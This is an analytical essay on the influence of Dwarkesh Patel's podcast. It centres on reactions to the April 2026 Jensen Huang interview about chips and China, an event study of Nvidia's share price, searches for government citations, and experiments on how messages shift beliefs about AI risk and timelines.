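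All three stories drew on the episode's section on China, which began after 57 minutes and lasted 37, according to Patel's timestamps. The first hour was about Nvidia's business, including its suppliers and its competition with Google's chips. "No one is talking about that hour," Mowshowitz wrote the day after the release.

He was exaggerating slightly, because Kantrowitz wrote about the competition with Google in his newsletter, Big Technology, a day later. But the news stories left out Huang's revealing admission that he had once failed to see how much money Anthropic would need. As a result, Google and Amazon invested early, and Anthropic built its models around their chips. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the admission was the most interesting moment of the interview.

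### The episode as evidence

The commentators used the interview in their own arguments. Huang had argued that withholding Nvidia's chips wouldn't stop China, because Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power and China had plenty of the same kind. Kantrowitz used the remark against him, arguing that if Anthropic could build a model that powerful on ordinary hardware, other companies might not need Nvidia either.

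Mowshowitz went through the interview point by point and found several contradictions. For example, Huang said that China already had enough chips, but also that Nvidia's sales would decide whether Chinese developers kept using its software. If China will build what it needs regardless, a ban on sales does little harm to US security, and selling to China doesn't do much to keep developers there on Nvidia's software.

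Many of the reactions Mowshowitz collected use Huang's own words as evidence for export controls. Huang had said that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips. Alec Stapp, co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, replied that the relevant measure is how many calculations the chips can do. Patel had told Huang that by this measure China had about a tenth of America's capacity. Huang also said that China had empty data centres with the power already connected. Theo Bearman and Peter Wildeford, who both favour controls, answered that if China has spare power and buildings, chips are what it lacks.

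Miessler (2026), in *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*, accepted Huang's point that it is useful to have a rival country depend on American technology. But he thought Huang never dealt with Patel's main objection, that the best chips would make China more dangerous immediately.

*Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, published in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, moved quickly from the interview to a policy that Huang and Patel had barely discussed. Its writer argued that the machines used to make chips matter more than the chips themselves, and that Congress should pass the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten the rules on selling those machines to China. The interview prompted the piece, but the argument for the bill does not depend on it.

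| Huang's remark | Who repeated it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic trained Mythos on "fairly mundane" capacity, which China also has | The Star, Tom's Hardware, NDTV, Kantrowitz, Mowshowitz |
| Nvidia is no "loser" | Tom's Hardware, NDTV, Kantrowitz, Mowshowitz |
| Americans and Chinese should discuss how not to use AI | The Star, NDTV, ChinaTalk, Mowshowitz |
| Comparing AI chips to nuclear weapons is "lunacy" | NDTV, Mowshowitz |
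| Anthropic accounts for all the growth in rival chips | Kantrowitz, Mowshowitz |
| He misjudged how much money Anthropic needed | Mowshowitz |

Of these seven pieces, three are news and four use the episode as evidence. None of the writers says the interview changed their mind about selling chips to China. But the sample is small and not random. Even if one in five of all articles about the interview included such a statement, a random sample of seven would contain none of them about 21% of the time.

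There are better reasons to think that few people changed their minds. Kantrowitz called the interview "something of a Rorschach test", because some people saw Huang standing up to a hostile interviewer and others saw him fall apart under reasonable questions. Sriram Krishnan, an investor who had joined the Trump administration as an adviser on AI, wrote that he could predict people's reactions from whether they already expected the leading labs to reach AGI soon. If he was right, the episode had little effect on those expectations.

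Some of the people Mowshowitz quoted described how the interview affected their opinions. Tenobrus, a pseudonymous commentator, wrote that it would have lowered their opinion of Huang as a thinker if that opinion had been high to begin with. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Encode, came away "completely unpersuaded" by the arguments but convinced that Huang was a force of nature. The interview may have changed Calvin's mind, then, but only about Huang's personality.

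Ball came closest to crediting the episode with a larger effect. He supports rapid AI development, and he thought the interview exposed how weak the usual case for it had become. He said he had been hinting in his writing that a new approach was needed, and would now "be explicit for a moment". The interview seems to have prompted him to say openly what he already believed.

Mowshowitz's selection isn't a fair sample of reactions either. He agrees with most of the people he quotes, and he left out most of Huang's defenders because he thought their arguments were poor. ChinaTalk also sided with Patel on the substance but gave Huang's defenders more space. It reprinted a long defence by a pseudonymous X user, teortaxes, who argued that Huang is worse than his critics at debating but no worse at predicting what will happen.

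### Was the news the guest or the show?

Huang runs the most valuable company in the world, and reporters cover what he says almost anywhere. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025), published in Fortune, covered his interview with the trading firm Citadel Securities. *Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026) covered his comment to Ezra Klein that labs should not release models they can't control. Patel's show also wasn't the only place where Huang objected to comparing his chips to nuclear weapons, as Tom's Hardware reported on another session where he did so.

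The Bloomberg story could therefore have come from almost any long interview in which Huang discussed Mythos and China. The reporter was probably following Huang, so the story is weak evidence that the reporter follows Patel.

But most interviewers didn't ask Huang to discuss those subjects. According to ChinaTalk, he had appeared on more than fifteen podcasts of an hour or longer since the United States introduced its chip controls in October 2022, and almost none of them really raised chips or China. Its writer was especially annoyed with John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defence who runs the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Hamre interviewed Huang without asking directly about export controls.

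Ben Thompson of Stratechery, who had interviewed Huang five times by March 2026, was the main exception. ChinaTalk's writer thought Thompson mostly told Huang how much he agreed with him. A friendly conversation can still produce news, but it is unlikely to prompt a remark like "You're not talking to somebody who woke up a loser."

Without Patel, reporters would probably still have written about Huang and China that spring, but they would not have had the "loser" exchange or written about Huang losing his temper. Patel's refusal to drop the subject led to that exchange and made the interview a bigger story. Many of the people writing about it used it as a lesson in how to question powerful executives. Alex Imas, an economist quoted by Mowshowitz, said that journalists should have started with this exchange months earlier, given how many interviews Huang had been doing.

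The interviews with Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever in late 2025 would be a better test of the show's ability to make news. Neither man ran a listed company, so fewer reporters had a professional reason to write up everything he said. The title of the Karpathy episode also contains an easily searched phrase about AGI, "still a decade away". If many outlets reported that phrase and named the podcast, the show would deserve more credit for the coverage than it does for coverage of the Huang interview. The comparison would also need to account for Karpathy's posts and talks from the same weeks, because some reporters could have got his opinions there.

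### Investors

Investors had reason to listen to Huang, since Nvidia makes up a large part of many portfolios. MBI Deep Dives' *Huang Isn't Planning to Wake Up a Loser*, a post in an investment newsletter, opens by urging readers to hear the whole episode instead of relying on clips or an AI summary. This counts as a mention, and it shows that its writer thought the full interview was worth more than an hour and a half of readers' time.

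Mowshowitz is also an investor, and he disclosed in his commentary that he owns Nvidia shares. He wrote that Huang's explanation of Nvidia's "moat", its lasting advantage over competitors, "doesn't show us much of a moat yet". In the same passage he said he was still happy to own the shares, so he apparently didn't trade on what he heard.

Professional investors leave fewer public citations. Banks send most of their research only to clients, and many funds do the same with their letters. An analyst who had heard Patel's interview would probably ask about Google's chips on an earnings call without mentioning the interview. A shared subject is not enough to establish a citation. In November 2026, Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund told its investors that Nvidia would lose its advantage, seven months after Patel had pressed Huang on the same possibility, but Aschenbrenner could have reached that view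 without the podcast.

Share prices offer an indirect way to look for a reaction. In an event study, economists compare how a share moved after some event with how it would normally have moved given the rest of the market that day. The difference is the abnormal return:

Abnormal return = share's return − (α + β × market's return)

Here β is the percentage the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is its usual daily gain or loss when the market doesn't move. Economists normally estimate both from several months of earlier prices. A rough estimate can set α to zero, since it makes little difference over two days, and use the β of 2.27 from Klick Analytics' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2026), which doesn't give the period that figure covers.

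Nvidia closed at $196.51 on 14 April, the day before the interview, and at $198.87 on the 15th, a gain of 1.2%, according to Stock Alarm. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 0.8% on the 15th, from 6,967.38 to 7,022.95, according to FRED's *S&P 500 (SP500)* (2026). Given a β of 2.27, Nvidia's expected gain was 1.8%, so its abnormal return (the actual gain minus the expected gain) was −0.6%.

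The table also includes the next day, with the index figure from WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 4/16/2026* (2026), and the three trading days before the interview.

| Trading day | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Expected for Nvidia | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | +2.6% | −0.1% | −0.3% | +2.8% |
| 13 April | +0.4% | +1.0% | +2.3% | −1.9% |
| 14 April | +3.8% | +1.2% | +2.7% | +1.1% |
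| 15 April (interview released) | +1.2% | +0.8% | +1.8% | −0.6% |
| 16 April | −0.3% | +0.3% | +0.6% | −0.9% |

(The abnormal returns come from unrounded figures, so one of them differs slightly from what the other columns give.)

Over the two days, Nvidia's stock did about 1.5% worse than expected, or roughly $70 billion for a company worth $4.7 trillion. This is almost certainly noise, since the abnormal return was larger on each of the three days before the interview. The result also depends on β. If Nvidia normally moved exactly in line with the market (β = 1), the abnormal returns would be +0.4% and −0.5%, which almost cancel out.

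Kantrowitz was right that Nvidia's stock "didn't flinch", which he attributed to the huge demand for its chips. The shares had moved by more than 1.2% on 33 of the previous 58 trading days, so the move on the 15th was smaller than usual.

Other news makes the test harder to interpret. KRMG's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 4/15/2026* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 reached a record that day on hopes that mediators would extend a ceasefire between the United States and Iran. The formula accounts for news that moves the whole market, but not for news that affects technology companies more than others. The Nasdaq, which is weighted towards technology companies, rose 1.6%, twice as much as the S&P 500. Nvidia's return was lower than both its expected return and the Nasdaq's, but one day's difference is very weak evidence.

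A null result like this doesn't show that investors ignored the interview, partly because the test can detect only a very large effect. If Nvidia's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% a day, the standard deviation over two days is 2% × √2, or 2.8%. The shares would then have to move about 5.5% more or less than expected, a change of around $260 billion in market value, for the usual 95% test to detect an effect. A thousand investors could have heard the episode and sold some shares without moving the price nearly that much.

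Investors could also have listened carefully and found no reason to trade. Share prices respond to new information about future profits, and most investors already knew that Huang wanted to sell chips to China. Some may have bought because he sounded confident about his supply chain, while others sold because he sounded defensive about Google, and their trades would have offset each other. An investor who became more worried about Nvidia's competitors might have decided not to buy more shares the following year.

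An interview that revealed new, specific information would make a better test, especially if the guest ran a smaller listed company that few analysts followed. Researchers would choose the episodes before looking at share prices, because anyone who tries enough guests and dates will eventually find a large abnormal return by chance.

### AI researchers and lab staff

The hardest part of tracing the podcast's influence through research papers would be deciding what each citation means. A paper on giving language models a better memory might open by quoting Sutskever's interview as evidence that the problem matters, but its experiments would be the same without the quotation. If the researchers wrote that they had chosen the experiment because of something he said, they would be crediting the episode with influencing their work. The first kind of citation is probably much more common, because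 a famous researcher's opinion is a convenient way to begin a paper and researchers seldom explain where they got an idea.

The pseudonymous researcher Gwern Branwen told Patel in an interview, "Papers do not tell you where the ideas come from in a truthful manner." Branwen published the transcript with his own notes as *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*. He was explaining why people had underrated computing power. Researchers often found things by trial and error, he said, then wrote them up as if they had reasoned their way there. If he is right, papers also leave out many of the conversations, blog posts and podcasts that shaped them, so a small number of citations would be weak evidence that researchers take nothing from the show.

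Some statements from lab staff, by contrast, would overstate the show's influence. When an AI company shares a clip of its own employee on Patel's show, it is advertising the employee's work. A fair measure of that influence would exclude posts by guests, their employers and anyone else involved in the episode. It would also count Patel's friends at Anthropic separately, since they could have heard an argument from him in person.

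Branwen has written the most detailed account of how an episode helped someone, though the episode was his own interview. In August 2024 he spoke to Patel for several hours, on condition that Patel didn't publish his voice or face. Patel re-enacted the conversation with a friend, Chris Painter, and replaced Painter with an avatar. The episode's title mentioned that Branwen lived on $12,000 a year, and Patel persuaded him to set up a page where people could donate.

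Branwen writes that the appeal "did far better than I expected". He received a six-figure sum over the next few years and many offers of short-term housing, so he brought forward a move to the San Francisco Bay Area, and from May 2025 he spent much more time there. Even $100,000, the smallest six-figure sum, would be more than eight years' income at the rate in the title.

Branwen clearly credits the episode with changing what he did. He says what changed and why, and he has no obvious reason to exaggerate. The episode's effect is still hard to separate from other causes. He was already well known among AI researchers, and a donation page with the same appeal might have raised a good deal from his regular readers without any podcast. He also writes that he "sped up" the move, which implies that he might have moved eventually and that the episode brought the move forward by an unknown amount.

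The donors' reasons are less clear. Some presumably discovered Branwen through Patel, while others may have read him for years and learned from the episode that he needed money. One rich admirer could have given most of the total. The donations show that the podcast reached people willing to give money to an AI writer, and the housing offers suggest that some of them had homes to share in or near San Francisco.

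The show may also have had a modest effect on Branwen before he appeared on it, by prompting him to give an interview. He says that as Patel interviewed more people about scaling (the idea that AI improves mainly through more computing power and data), he wanted to put his own small part of that history on record. People had been asking him to go on a podcast for some time, and he chose Patel's partly because he thought Patel did the best work in the field.

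An account like this from an ordinary listener would be better evidence of the show's influence than one from a guest, because every guest gets publicity. The search found no listener who credited an episode with a new job or a choice of research topic, but it wasn't aimed at such accounts. They probably exist, because an audience of several hundred thousand, with many young engineers, should include at least a few people who heard an interview and applied to an AI lab soon afterwards.

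How much these stories show depends partly on what the person was planning before the episode. Somebody who was already applying to labs might remember an interview as the turning point because it makes a good story. A dated message to a friend or a draft application from the week before the episode would be better evidence than a memory from two years later.

Jane Street, a trading firm that advertises on the show, may have the best records of the show's influence, since it can probably trace some job applications to those advertisements. Anyone it hired that way changed jobs partly because of the show, but their decision may have had nothing to do with what any guest said about AI.

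## Citations by officials and legislators

The show is harder to find in official documents than in newsletters, because official documents mostly cite laws, agencies and newspapers. A short search for the show's name in congressional records found no mention of it, nor did a similar search of records from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Because the searches were brief, they are weak evidence that no citations exist. They also left out White House papers, Hansard (the record of the British Parliament), EU documents, the International AI Safety Report and think-tank papers, any of which could contain citations.

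The search may have missed at least one citation. Mercury reported in its 2024 profile of Patel that his interview with Dario Amodei was in the congressional record. Members of Congress can add all sorts of documents to the record, and witnesses submit written statements with many footnotes, so the citation can't be graded without knowing who used the interview, when, and for what. But if Mercury is right, the search could easily have missed other citations too.

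### Listeners in the White House

The best evidence that anyone in government listens to the podcast comes from Sriram Krishnan, an investor who became a White House adviser on AI. When the Karpathy interview came out in October 2025, Krishnan highly recommended it and singled out part of the discussion of education, according to Mowshowitz's review, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Six months later he commented on reactions to the Huang interview, so he is probably a regular listener.

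That gives some support to the sponsor page's claim about leaders in government. But Krishnan may well have picked up the habit in the technology industry, before he came to Washington, so his example is weak evidence about career officials or congressional staff. And liking a passage about education doesn't mean he changed his mind about AGI or China.

Karpathy's forecast that AGI was about a decade away may also have reached David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar. Fortune (2025) reported that the interview in which Karpathy made it had "sent shockwaves through the tech world". On 3 November the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) posted a conversation with Sacks, *David Sacks* (2025). StationLM's *Replay 2025*, a machine-written summary of what appears to be the same conversation, lists Karpathy's forecast among the topics discussed.

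The summary doesn't make clear who brought up Karpathy or whether anyone named Patel. Marc Andreessen, one of the interviewers and a past guest of Patel's, may have brought him up. Sacks also had little need of the forecast. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), published by Axios, reports that he had helped build President Trump's AI agenda on the view that China, rather than catastrophic risk, was the main threat. The White House had published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, three months before Karpathy's interview.

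### Guests who had held office

Tony Blair, Dominic Cummings and Elon Musk appeared on the show after leaving government. Blair, British prime minister until 2007, appeared in 2024. Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser until November 2020, appeared in 2023. Musk left his job in the Trump administration in May 2025 and gave Patel an interview in February 2026.

Patel's interviews with former officials such as Tony Blair show that he can persuade well-known people to give him an hour or two. Former officials are easier to get than serving ones because they have more time and can speak more freely. Most of the information in an interview also goes from the guest to the audience. Blair might have told one of the governments his institute advises about something Patel said, but showing that would take separate evidence, such as a memo or a colleague's account.

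Paul Christiano first appeared on the podcast in October 2023. The following April, the US Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute. He was already one of the best-known researchers in the field, so the department would probably have known of him without the podcast.

Sarah Paine was a government employee when she first appeared on the podcast, because the Naval War College is part of the US Navy, but she taught strategy rather than setting it. If Patel's account of the college president's reaction is right, at least one senior naval officer has heard of the show.

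### Quoting Jensen Huang

The April 2026 interview with Huang should have been Patel's most useful one for legislators. It dealt at length with selling chips to China, and senators were already examining Huang's public statements. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reported on 24 March that Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had written to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking him to investigate whether Huang's remarks had influenced the decision to let Nvidia sell chips to China.

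Other officials and witnesses quoted Huang. The examples in the table come from testimony published by the Washington think tank FDD (2026), a senator's letter on Capitol Releases, and a letter from Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

| Who quoted Huang | When | What he had said | Where he had said it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A witness before the House Foreign Affairs Committee | 14 January 2026 | "China is going to win the AI race" | Financial Times, November 2025 |
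| Senator Chris Coons | About 30 April 2026 | Nvidia had received the approvals it needed | To a group of reporters, 17 March 2026 |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren | 1 June 2026 | There was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" | Bloomberg, 2025 |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren | 1 June 2026 | Nvidia's market share in China had "dropped to zero" | An interview, 30 April 2026 |

None of these remarks comes from Patel's interview, which was about two weeks old when Coons wrote and almost seven weeks old when Warren did.

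Both senators wanted claims they could check. Lutnick had testified that no H200 chips had gone to China because the Chinese government hadn't allowed the sale, so Coons asked how that fitted with Huang's remark about approvals. Warren contrasted the claim that there was "no evidence" of diversion with criminal cases over smuggled chips, including one involving $510 million of servers. The most widely shared remarks from Patel's interview were less useful for this. For example, Huang called it "lunacy" to compare chips to nuclear weapons, an opinion that senators can dispute but can't disprove with an indictment.

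John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on competition with China, rejected Huang's claim that nobody needed to worry about the Chinese military using Nvidia's chips, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Huang had made the claim the previous July, probably to Fareed Zakaria of CNN, since ChinaTalk quotes a very similar answer he gave Zakaria. The committee also mocked Huang for saying that China was "nanoseconds behind" in AI, according to *US govt committee slams Nvidia over shared campus with banned Huawei affiliate* in Tom's Hardware. The committee wrote that China had been "in Nvidia's backyard" for years, because Nvidia had shared a campus with an affiliate of the Chinese company Huawei.

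### A podcast that a senator did cite

Warren's letter shows that senators will cite a podcast. PC Gamer's *In China we have now dropped to zero* reports that Huang made his remark about market share on the podcast of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with AI and national security. Warren's footnote, which links to a moment 28 minutes into a YouTube video, almost certainly cites that interview. The footnote is one of 25, and most of the others cite news reports, regulations and government press releases.

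The footnote in Warren's letter reads only "Interview with Jensen Huang, April 30, 2026", followed by the link. Searching the letter for the podcast's name would therefore find nothing. A footnote to Patel's interview could take the same form, so a proper search would also have to look for the episode's web address and release date.

### Three hearings

On 16 April, the day after Patel released the Huang interview, the House China committee held a hearing on how China gets hold of American AI. House Select Committee Democrats' summary of members' questions, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026), doesn't mention the interview, though one day would have been very little time to use it.

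Representative André Carson asked whether China would be as careful as Anthropic if it built a model as powerful as Mythos. Patel had just discussed a similar subject with Huang. But Anthropic had announced Mythos the week before, so Carson would have had good reason to ask about it anyway.

David Feith, a former National Security Council official, answered four common questions about export controls at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June. One was whether to measure success by America's share of the Chinese market, an idea close to Huang's case for selling there. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, didn't attribute the arguments he was answering to Huang or anyone else.

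Feith's figures don't seem to come from Patel either. Patel had put China's computing capacity at about a tenth of America's. Feith used an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Patel's figure covers what a country has and Feith's covers what a company makes in a year, but a witness relying on the podcast would more likely have said a tenth. Feith did cite a newsletter, Exponential View, so he wasn't limiting himself to official sources.

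When Huang himself testified to the same committee on 3 December, senators had more urgent subjects to raise. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, lists smuggling, Nvidia's sales to a Singapore company called Megaspeed, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, did not mention Patel's show in his opening statement.

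*An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) reports that Warren accused Huang of lying about smuggling, the Chinese military's access to chips and having counted Megaspeed's chips. She didn't attribute any of these statements to the April interview either. The hearing lasted just over three hours, though, and a senator could have quoted the interview during the questions.

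Officials who wanted Huang's opinion on China did not need the podcast to get it. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, had appeared on stage with him at Stanford on 9 April (Lee, 2026). Huang discussed open-source AI with Senator Mark Warner in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026), and Warren complained that he had found time for a private dinner with Republican senators after declining to testify in June. If Huang changed any legislators' minds, he probably did so in person rather than through the podcast.

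### The route through think tanks

An episode can also reach officials through people who write for them. An analyst might hear an argument on the show and put it in a paper, and a witness might then cite the paper to Congress. Readers of the testimony would not know that the argument came from a podcast. This route is plausible because several people who work on AI policy responded to the Huang interview, including Alec Stapp, whose Institute for Progress supplied Feith's estimate.

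Events can also suggest influence where there is none. ChinaTalk's writer used the interview to argue for the MATCH Act, the bill on chipmaking machines, and two months later Feith recommended the same bill to the Senate. But the bill was already under consideration when ChinaTalk wrote about it, so this sequence doesn't show that the podcast influenced Congress. Showing that would require more specific evidence, such as a think-tank paper that cites an episode for an argument and a later bill that adopts that argument.

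### What an empty search means

Officials seldom cite podcasts, so finding no citations is weak evidence that they don't listen. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 officials follow the show, that each writes ten documents about AI in a year, and that each document has a 1 in 200 chance of naming it. The chance that none of the 300 documents does so is:

(1 − 1/200)^300 ≈ 22%

If 30 officials listened, a search of only 60 of the documents would still find nothing about 74% of the time, while if none listened, any search would find nothing. If 30 listeners and none seemed equally likely at first, the chance of 30 would fall to 43% after finding nothing in 60 documents and to 18% after finding nothing in all of them.

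The searches for Patel's show were brief, so they should lower estimates of its influence on government only slightly. But a claim that it has such influence needs positive evidence, which the searches didn't provide. Krishnan's recommendation is good evidence that one adviser listened, but no official document found so far shows that he or anyone else in government acted on what they heard.

The *All-In* podcast, by comparison, is connected to government through its hosts, whether or not officials cite it. Sacks, one of the hosts, became co-chair of Trump's science council after leaving the czar's job, and another host, David Friedberg, is also a member. In the spring of 2026 the White House considered a 90-day review of the most capable AI models before release. Basu reports that Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that it could slow American labs while China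 raced ahead.

Sacks could give that warning directly to the president, so this is more evidence of the hosts' influence than of any episode's. It still shows who gave the advice, what they said and which decision changed. No comparable evidence has emerged for Patel, who holds no government post.

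## Whether the show changed beliefs about AI timelines and a race with China

An official can change their mind because of an interview without ever citing it, so the shortage of official citations doesn't settle whether the show changed anyone's beliefs. Settling that would require testing the beliefs themselves.

### What a convincing test needs

To measure an episode's effect on beliefs, researchers would have to survey people before and after they heard it, and put the same questions on the same dates to a comparison group who didn't. The guest's message would also have to be hard to find elsewhere at the time, or the comparison group could pick it up from an article or a lecture. The effect would be the difference between the two groups' average changes in belief.

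No published study of Patel's show seems to meet these conditions. A search of research on attitudes to AI found none, though the search didn't include the show's name and could have missed a small study.

Such a study would be easy to run on the public and hard to run on the people who matter most to the claim. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about this many people:

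n = 16σ² / δ²

Here δ is the size of the effect and σ is the standard deviation of people's changes. Suppose, for illustration, that an episode raises listeners' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2030 by 6 percentage points, and that σ is 15 points. Each group then needs 100 people. But many people who agree to listen to a two-hour interview won't. If only three in ten do, the average effect in the group asked to listen falls to 1.8 points, and each group needs about 1,100 people. An online panel could supply that many, but Congress surely doesn't have 2,200 aides who work on AI.

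### The nearest experiments

The largest experiments on how messages about AI persuade people used headlines. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The headlines about catastrophic risks raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, proportionally about half as much, and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses.

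*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is more relevant to the claim about Patel, because its participants were AI experts and one of its texts was by a guest of the show. Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers, and gave each a randomly chosen passage. The passages came from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a well-known warning about technology by Bill Joy, and, as a baseline, a WIRED article that avoided the subject of AGI. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, including "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which 42% agreed with at the start. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario was no more persuasive than the WIRED article.

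This result is weaker than it looks because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Experts' initial ratings of one central statement, that catastrophic risks are overstated, had a standard deviation of 1.19. Assuming a correlation of 0.7 between their answers before and after reading, a difference between two passages would have to reach about half a point to be significant. That is twice the effect Hoes and Gilardi found, so Field could easily have missed an effect the size of theirs. Some respondents explained why they weren't persuaded. One objected to extrapolating "naively" from a graph, probably in reaction to Aschenbrenner, whose case relies heavily on trend lines.

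In UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested messages about AI timelines on 2,440 Americans. They told some respondents that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, told others it would do so by 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. According to the abstract, any forecast made people more concerned about unemployment, but the earlier dates generally didn't worry them more than the later ones. None of the forecasts changed their support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income.

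A second account, UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), reports that telling people about shorter timelines made them slightly more anxious but did little to change when they expected the job losses. This is the most direct evidence on timeline beliefs, and it suggests that people don't simply adopt a date they are given. But a short message from strangers is very different from Patel's show, where a listener who has followed him for years hears a guest defend a date for two hours and hears Patel argue back.

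An event at Harvard in March 2026 was much more like an episode. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience had another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people there gave before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

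Newcomers changed the most:

| How much people had heard about the subject before | Number | Average change in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 points |

(One person had heard nothing at all, and only two of the ten experts changed their answers.)

There was no comparison group, but that matters less over an hour than it would over a month, because little else could have changed people's minds so quickly. A bigger problem is that people who have just listened to a speaker may feel they ought to agree. Both researchers were also on stage, and one of them was the speaker.

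Regular listeners to Patel's AI episodes have presumably heard a lot about the subject already. If they respond like the people in that row of the table, an episode would change their estimates by closer to 3 points than 12. Changes of that size could add up over several episodes, but each would be much smaller than the claim about the show suggests.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, also got a clear reaction from a single session, in which 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards the readers thought AI's effect on society was less positive, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if a real change had occurred than if it hadn't. They also had less confidence in safety testing, but the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after, always in the same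 order, which may have caused part of that change. The evidence on whether readers became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers seem to have stayed about the same, so people can evidently come to view AI less favourably without revising their predictions about it.

These experiments provide almost no evidence of how long a change lasts. Field lists this among the limits of his study, while Kestin and Soares, and Hou and colleagues, asked their questions on the same day. A listener's alarm after an interview may fade within days.

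Experiments on rivalry with China are harder to find. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes one, conducted before the podcast existed, that tested messages about an AI arms race. Its main lesson, stated in a heading, is that communicating the dangers of such a race "requires explaining policy trade-offs". No similar experiment from 2025 or 2026 turned up.

### *Situational Awareness* and the race with China

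Without an experiment, we can try to trace a particular argument from the show to people with power, and Aschenbrenner's is the obvious choice. In June 2024 he argued, both in *Situational Awareness* and in his interview with Patel, that AGI could arrive by 2027 and that the United States had to reach it before China.

In a September 2024 post on X, Donald Trump's daughter Ivanka recommended the essay, rather than the interview, as an important read and repeated the essay's forecast of AGI by 2027.

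Two months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted that the government would end up running such a project, but the text of the recommendation credits neither the essay nor the interview, and the comparison wasn't new. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". An official could have picked up the phrase from Altman, from Aschenbrenner, or from a history of the atomic bomb.

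Transformer's history also credits the widely read essay *Situational Awareness*, not the interview, with spreading the idea of a race.

Ivanka Trump, or whoever sent her the essay, could still have learned about it from Patel's interview. The essay and the interview came out together, so we can't use timing to separate their effects. If Patel had released the interview a month later, we could look for a second jump in the essay's readership.

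The belief that the US is in an AI race with China is much older than Aschenbrenner's interview. Transformer traces American fears of losing to China in AI back to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world by 2030. Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for tighter controls on equipment for making chips. The Biden administration introduced broad controls in October 2022, 20 months before the interview came out.

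(The article has a point of view. Its author has co-written a paper on how the technology industry used the idea of a race, and Transformer's main funder also paid for some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy. The dates are easy to check, however, and they are what matters here.)

Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, members of the Biden administration were already worrying about AGI. The ideas that it was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give its first owner a lasting advantage became popular in policy circles. Much of this was therefore familiar to Aschenbrenner's audience, though he could still have added something by giving the race an end date of 2027.

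The Trump administration kept the language of a race, but several of its officials rejected the idea of imminent AGI and wanted to sell American chips abroad. This fits badly with the theory that Aschenbrenner persuaded the government. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, is the one official we have good reason to think listened to the show regularly. He disagreed with the forecast Aschenbrenner presented on it, calling imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as quoted in Transformer. He praised the Karpathy interview, which was much closer to his own view.

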